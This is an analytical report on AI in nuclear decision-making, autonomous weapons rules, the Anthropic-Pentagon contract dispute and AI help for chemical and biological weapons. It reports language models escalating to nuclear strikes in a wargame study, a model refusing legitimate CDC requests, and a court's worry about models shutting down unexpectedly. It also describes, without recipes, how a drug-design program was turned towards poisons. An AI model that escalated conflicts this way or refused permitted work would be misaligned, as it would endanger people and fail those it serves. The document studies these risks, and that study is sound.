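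In early December 2026 the committee's clause was still a draft. The Senate had failed to open debate on the defence bill on 14 July, when a procedural motion got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), not to its rules on AI. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk and by 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step towards attaching the bill to a package that would keep the government open past 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that talks were making progress but had not settled the limits on operations against Iran.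 The nuclear clause could therefore become law within weeks, or fail with the rest of the bill because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

The next day, 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended its first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, quotes their warning that AI in command "and early warning systems" could raise the risks. The Senate's clause omits early warning. But the treaty binds only its parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

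### When AI supplies the warning

Critics of these rules argue that a human decision means little if software has already determined what the human believes, which options he sees and how long he has to decide. Isabelle Williams, for example, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped events up so much that they need more AI to keep pace.

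The head of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data. His statement does not imply that software takes part in a launch decision, but such analysis could well inform one.

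AI could do the most good in early warning. American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) collects several proposed improvements. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches, or detect broken sensors from odd patterns in their readings. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so detecting broken sensors could be very useful.

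How far such software helps depends on some arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in every million events the sensors register is a real attack. A classifier catches 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Out of a million events it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones. So the chance that any given alarm is real is

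0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand, even though the classifier is at least 99 per cent accurate on both kinds of event. Better software that made a tenth as many false alarms would raise the figure to about one in a hundred. This is a real gain, but still a terrible basis for a nuclear war.

Adding a second sensor with the same error rates helps much more, if its errors are independent of the first one's. Only about one harmless event in a million would set off both, and an alarm from both would be real about half the time. This is why the United States looks for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, satellites and radars. In June 1980, when a faulty computer component made American warning screens falsely show missiles, officers could compare the screens with the sensors themselves, which showed none.

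AI might damage the check that independent satellites and radars provide. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. A combined picture is easier to read in a crisis, but if one model produces it, a single flaw in that model can corrupt everything the president sees, even though the satellites and radars are still independent. Officers could protect against this by keeping the raw readings on separate screens and having people trained to read them.

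It is harder to predict whether AI will give a leader more or less time to decide. If software does in seconds what took analysts several minutes, the president could use those minutes to think. Kimball expects militaries to use the speed to operate faster instead, and expects oversight of both the decisions and the plans behind them to suffer. Both are possible, because the technology doesn't determine how people use the time it saves. Rules and exercises could reserve that time for the president, but none of the rules above does.

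AI could also influence events before anyone detects a launch. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in The New Republic, describes "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles while they are still on the ground. An AI system that predicts a launch could prompt a conventional strike on nuclear forces. The Senate's clause would not apply, because the United States would not be launching a nuclear weapon. The enemy might still respond with one, and if it feared losing its missiles this way, it would have reason to fire them early. John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, has called constant AI surveillance of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing" for much the same reason.

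The article's main example is Rhombus Power, a company whose system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent success rate is not very informative without knowing what the predictions were about or how many of the errors were false alarms, though it sounds poor for nuclear purposes. But Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for a nuclear strike, although it could have been mistaken for it.

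The objection is right that a signature at the end of the process is not enough. Human control requires a person with the time and information to refuse, and a president who knows only what one model tells him has neither in any useful sense. The launch rules are still useful because they rule out a system like the automatic Perimeter that Soviet leaders turned down, in which a false input leads to a launch without anyone having a chance to doubt it. Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a computer's warning in 1983, and a false warning can be caught this way only if a person reviews it.

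### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If software also drafted the options, it would matter which kinds it preferred. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

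The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, running from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

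The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained "territory" in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally rising one to three rungs, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

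Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Deadlines changed the results. Without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all 4 of its games against other models. When games ended at a fixed turn, it won 6 of 8. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting positions, in 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the less severe actions it had chosen.

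Press accounts disagree about what the study's most quoted figure, 95 per cent, measures. Some apply it to games with nuclear threats and others to games with nuclear use. In the paper, Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and also that 95 per cent "saw tactical nuclear use". Both can be true, since 20 out of 21 games is 95 per cent, and in one game, GPT-5.2 against itself, neither side went beyond signalling.

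The figure for use needs a correction. Payne counts every action with a value of 450 or more as tactical use, but two rungs in that range, at 850 and 950, are only threats of a strategic strike. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use, so the error is probably three games at most. Even if it is three, models used nuclear weapons in at least 17 of the 21 games, or about 81 per cent.

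The study's design partly explains this high rate. A model playing to win had good reason to escalate, and the scenarios added pressure to do so. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, it had been told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the story. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

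The study is good evidence that these three models will choose nuclear strikes in a game that rewards such strikes, and that a model that is cautious in one setting may not be in another. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have misjudged how it behaves under a deadline, and the deadlines in a real nuclear crisis are very short. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but the results matter for software that advises commanders. He is concerned about target selection, assessments of escalation and crisis communication.

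The games don't show whether a model could gain access to a real missile, no matter how often it chose all-out war. A model launched by choosing an option from a list, and the program carried it out. There was no president to authenticate, no message to forge, and no crew to turn the keys.

### Fail-safe reviews and other remedies

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent reviews are repeated at intervals and examine how nuclear weapons and the systems around them might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind the earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central,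 and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it goes into service.

Such a review could cover what the launch rules leave out. Reviewers could trace a warning from the satellite to the president's briefing, find each point where a model filters or summarises it, and ask what the officers there would see if the model were wrong. They could look for shared software that makes two supposedly independent sensors fail together. They could also test an advisory model both with and without a deadline, which Payne's results suggest is necessary.

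The government that owns the weapons chooses the reviewers, keeps most of the findings secret and decides whether to act on them, so a review helps mainly when that government wants to avoid a mistake. A review every ten or twenty years suits a missile silo, but an AI model may have several new versions within a year, and each would need at least some new testing.

Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would be simpler to state and would have the force of law. But targeting is only one of the places where AI can influence a decision, and a ban covering all of them would also prohibit the software that catches faulty sensors. It makes more sense to prohibit AI in the few steps that lead directly to a launch and require testing and independent checks for the rest.

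The most effective remedy may have little to do with AI. A warning is so dangerous because a president might act on it within minutes, before anything has exploded. If the United States planned to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, as Soviet procedure required, a false alarm from a classifier would not lead to a launch, because no missiles would arrive. The drawback is that a real first strike could destroy many of the land-based missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and could retaliate if someone with the authority to give the order also survived.

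## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may direct AI in weapons

No American statute forbids a conventional weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The main rule on such weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, had contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop these two exclusions in early 2026, the government tried to cut it off from all federal and defence business. The dispute was over whether the company that makes a model may restrict what the lawful owner of the weapons tells the model to do.

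The fullest public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August after both sides had submitted emails and sworn statements.

### From a memo to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms for these users were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these exclusions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with the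 company.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy with a section whose heading included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that section he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all the department's contracts for AI services.

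Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft language from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

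Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. Michael wrote the four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

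OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In its published account, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but listed mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons as red lines. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintained that the contract held the Pentagon to the policies in force when both sides signed it. But those policies do not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids less than it seems to.

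OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control of its safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press obtained, though he had a commercial interest in thinking so. OpenAI's approach was stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a company that runs a filter can block a request, whereas Anthropic had only a contractual promise and no technical means to enforce it.

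### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case is about accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who are responsible for the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If suppliers may add their own rules, a commander has to know each supplier's rules and interpret them under pressure. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. That would be unworkable for an officer with a drone swarm a minute away.

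A model can also refuse a legitimate request. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff presumably have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. A refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but he identified nothing the company did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Hegseth also undercut the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto when he said at the February meeting that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute. If so, Anthropic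 could withdraw its own product but could not stop the department from using another company's. The veto argument would be much stronger if every capable company refused the same use, because private firms would then be deciding which weapons the country could have.

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Language models can respond in ways their trainers did not want, which is more dangerous when the models act with little supervision. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not second-guessing military operations. A manufacturer has good reason not to sell a product for use in conditions where it knows the product fails.

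The Pentagon could answer that it tests models itself and should decide when they are ready. But combat is hard to reproduce in a test, and a model may behave differently under pressure, as GPT-5.2 did in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises. Anthropic's reliability argument is still only temporary, because a later model may be reliable enough.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. American agencies can lawfully buy commercial records of where people go and what they do online. Analysts never had time to combine these records into a profile of every citizen, but a model could. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for this, so a contract that permits every lawful use permits something legislators never considered. The same gap exists for weapons, since no statute bans autonomous ones.

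Filling a gap in the law is normally Congress's job. A supplier's contract is a poor substitute because it covers only that company's product, and only for as long as the customer wants it. Amodei seems to have accepted this, since he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The disagreement about who should set the limits would matter less if Congress had set them.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

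Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is doing neither.

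Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with the Pentagon's use of Claude. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the company cannot see the prompts, modify the model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides whether to install it, and that nobody had given a concrete reason to think Anthropic planned sabotage. Such tests might not find a well-hidden backdoor, but the government offered no evidence that they would fail.

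Lin's order protected Anthropic from punishment but gave it no say in how the military uses AI. The Pentagon remained "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and demand "all lawful uses" from other suppliers. Lin did not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons or whether a supplier should limit that use. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

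Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and challenges to that designation go to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. This law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. In April three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

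On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but the restrictions the company trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of this, including "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

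The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The two exclusions at the centre of the dispute were contractual, so they could not have made Claude stop working. Katsas is right that a restriction can disrupt an operation even when the company that imposes it means well, but only restrictions from training could make the model stop working. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could apply the supply chain label to nearly all of these companies. Anthropic objected in its request for a rehearing on 13 October that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor",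 according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

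For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Huamani notes that the ruling does not stop other agencies from using it. The military was still using Claude in March, after the ban, to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

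### How a model gets from a contract to a weapon

A contract by itself gives a model very little access. Before the model can affect a weapon, people have to install it on a military network, connect it to other software and decide what that software may do without human approval. A different safeguard applies at each step.

| Step | Main safeguard | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a model for government use | Training to refuse some requests | The developer |
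| The developer and the Pentagon agree terms | Excluded uses | Both together, or the Pentagon alone by changing supplier |
| The Pentagon installs the model on a classified network | Security vetting and tests of each version | The Pentagon |
| Staff begin to use it | Monitoring and filters | Whoever runs them |
| A contractor connects it to targeting software | Limits on data and tools, and a person who approves targets | The Pentagon, through its contractor |
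| The software sends targets to a drone or missile | Weapons review and a means of calling off the attack | The Pentagon's leaders |

Anthropic's influence ended early in this sequence. In the commercial version of Claude, the company can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an officer had used Claude Gov for an excluded purpose, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

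The model's access increases most when it is connected to targeting software. Without that connection, a chatbot on a classified network can summarise intelligence but cannot attack anything. A contractor can connect it by writing software that gives the model drone video and intercepted messages and passes its answers to other programs. At first the model might list possible targets for an officer to investigate. Later it might rank them for the officer to approve, and later still a drone might attack the top target unless someone objected. Nobody has to retrain the model for any of this, because an administrator only changes what the surrounding software may do without a person's approval.

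A person who approves all attacks can also have hardly any control over them if there is too little time to check each target. In an invented example, the software proposes 1,000 targets, and 30 of them are mistakes. An officer who has ten minutes for each target might catch 20 of the mistakes, so the military would carry out 10 wrongful attacks. With ten seconds for each, the officer might catch only 3, and the military would carry out 27.

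Running a model only in the cloud, as OpenAI agreed to do, helps prevent it from controlling a drone that has lost its connection. The largest language models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so a disconnected drone has to rely on simpler software. But a model in a distant data centre could still choose the targets and send them to the drones before they took off.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

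The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

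The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the right level of human judgement differs between weapons and situations. It said people can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. An officer who sends drones to attack any enemy radar within a certain area for the next hour may therefore meet the standard without seeing a target.

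This flexibility makes sense because a gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire within seconds and would be useless if an officer had to approve every burst. But the same phrase can cover a system that hunts people in a city for a week, and the Pentagon decides whether the level of human judgement is appropriate in that case. The directive therefore does not guarantee human control over each use of force.

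A proposed autonomous weapon normally goes through two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the military fields it. The developers have to show that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who adapts, that it will stay within the limits of time and area that its commander sets, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also need realistic tests and a legal review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering approve weapons at the first review. Emil Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its exclusion of autonomous weapons, holds the research and engineering post, so he would also help decide which of these weapons go ahead.

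Senior reviews are not required for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, or for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for language models. If software recommends a target to an officer who has ten seconds to decide, the weapon still officially counts as semi-autonomous, so it can avoid the senior reviews even if the officer almost never disagrees.

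### The Senate draft and a new command

Pentagon officials want to revise the directive, and there are some good reasons to do so. Reviews designed for weapons that take years to build are a poor fit for cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks. But a revision could also drop the reviews or weaken the phrase about human judgement. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive but has no power to approve them in advance.

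The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which also contains the ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, would set legal requirements for autonomous weapons on human supervision, termination, records and testing. These would apply to every company's models, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by rewriting a policy or changing supplier. They would allow more than Anthropic's exclusion does, because a weapon that met them could still choose its own targets.

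Requiring a human to supervise a weapon and be able to stop it conflicts with one of the main military reasons for autonomy. Armies want drones that can find their own targets partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and a supervisor who has lost the link cannot call off an attack. Lawmakers could require such a drone to return or shut down when it loses contact, which would make it safer but much less useful against an enemy with good jammers. Or they could accept limits that the operator sets before launch, such as a small area and a short time, but supervision would then mean little more than it does under the directive.

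Records could help prevent further wrongful attacks after the first. If the software stored what the model received, what it recommended and how long the officer had to respond, investigators could tell whether the model made an error or the officer was careless. They could also find units where officers approved every recommendation. Testing needs to cover the whole system, because a model that performs well in a chat window may behave differently when it receives poor video and has to answer within a second.

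The Pentagon also plans a command for autonomous warfare. A single command could train operators properly and spread the lessons of an accident faster than scattered units could. But it would exist to use these weapons, so its commanders would have reason to resist rules that slowed them down. If it also controlled the drones, the targeting software and the officers who approve the targets, few people outside the command could stop a bad order. The Senate's requirements would apply to the command too, if they became law.

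## A drug-design program turned towards poisons, and AI help for terrorists

A terrorist group usually has to make its own weapons, whereas the Pentagon already owns those it might connect to an AI system. AI would therefore be useful to the group earlier, in choosing a weapon and learning how to make it. Chemical and biological weapons cause the most concern, because small quantities can kill many people and the science behind them overlaps heavily with medicine. In 2021 a drug company tested whether its own drug-design software could also design poisons.

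The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to search for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited it to speak about how people could misuse such technology, which its researchers said they had never considered. To prepare, the researchers made one change to one of their programs, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours the program had generated 40,000 molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew (2022) reports that it took under six hours and "a couple tweaks" rather than one.

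Such a small change was enough because these programs already estimate toxicity. One part of the program generates candidate molecules. Another part predicts their properties and turns the predictions into a score, and the generator then produces more candidates like the ones that scored well. Drug designers want a molecule that acts on the body without poisoning it, so high predicted toxicity normally lowers the score. The researchers made it raise the score instead, which directed the search towards poisons without their having to add any information about them.

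The company had changed the program's goal but not its capabilities. Its ability to design poisons was a by-product of a feature meant to protect patients, and removing that feature to prevent misuse would make the program worse at designing safe drugs.

The 40,000 molecules included a known nerve agent, a few salt-sized grains of which can kill a person, and new molecules that the program rated as even more toxic. The known agent is good evidence that the search could find real poisons, but it is little help in estimating how many of the others would be poisonous. King's College London calls the whole list highly toxic. Nobody made any of the molecules, though, so for the new ones this is only a prediction.

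### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Anyone who wanted to use such a list would first have to find out which predictions were right. A program that searches for the highest predicted toxicity will also tend to pick molecules whose toxicity it has overestimated, and only laboratory tests can distinguish these from the real poisons. The person would then need a workable way to make the molecule, the precursor chemicals, enough skill to produce a useful quantity without being killed by it, and a way to spread it so that people received a harmful dose. The program helped with none of these steps. A state with a chemical weapons programme could do them all, but it would need the list less because the agents it already knows are deadly enough.

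Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, shows how hard the later steps can be. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Members made large amounts of a bacterial toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, as The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts. Crude production methods had left the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had moved on to anthrax. In 1993 members released spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but the release injured nobody.

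The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people by releasing a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

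Danzig's team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) further analyses the difficulties those members met. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) treats the failed biological programme as a key case for judging terrorist risk, partly because there are so few others. One cult is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, Aum had the intent, its own laboratories, scientists and several years to work, and it could not make a biological agent that harmed anyone. Its members may not have known that their product was harmless. An adviser who could diagnose a failed experiment might have helped them a great deal, and the main worry about chatbots in this field is that they could become such an adviser.

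### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 AI models seemed able to give that kind of advice. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But written questions from experts are a poor guide to how well a beginner would do in a laboratory with a chatbot's help.

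*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this directly. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

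The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Such low numbers also make the trial weak evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

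Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

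The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate handicap to a more than twofold improvement, though the estimated probability of some improvement was 85.5 per cent. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect.

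One explanation for the weak effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, and the novices could not tell. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' chats and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. These errors make the result less reassuring, because developers can correct a model's mistakes more easily than they can give novices laboratory skills.

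The trial could also understate today's danger because the models dated from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But it could overstate the danger because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, while a terrorist would have to find space, equipment and materials without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one process. The trial covered only biology, so it doesn't show how much AI would help with chemistry, where Danzig thought a person could get further by following a recipe.

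Computer-based studies have had more alarming results than the laboratory trial. Scale Labs, which worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, reports that non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several tests of biosecurity tasks, and consistently beat people who had only internet search. These participants did no laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. The gap between their results and those of the laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat a high test score as a measure of how many people could make a weapon.

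Automation could narrow the gap. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. They cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running. In August, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes, which infect only bacteria. Both projects relied on experts with excellent facilities, so neither shows that a novice could do the same. But they do show that AI can now contribute more to the process than advice.

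### When developers treat a model as dangerous

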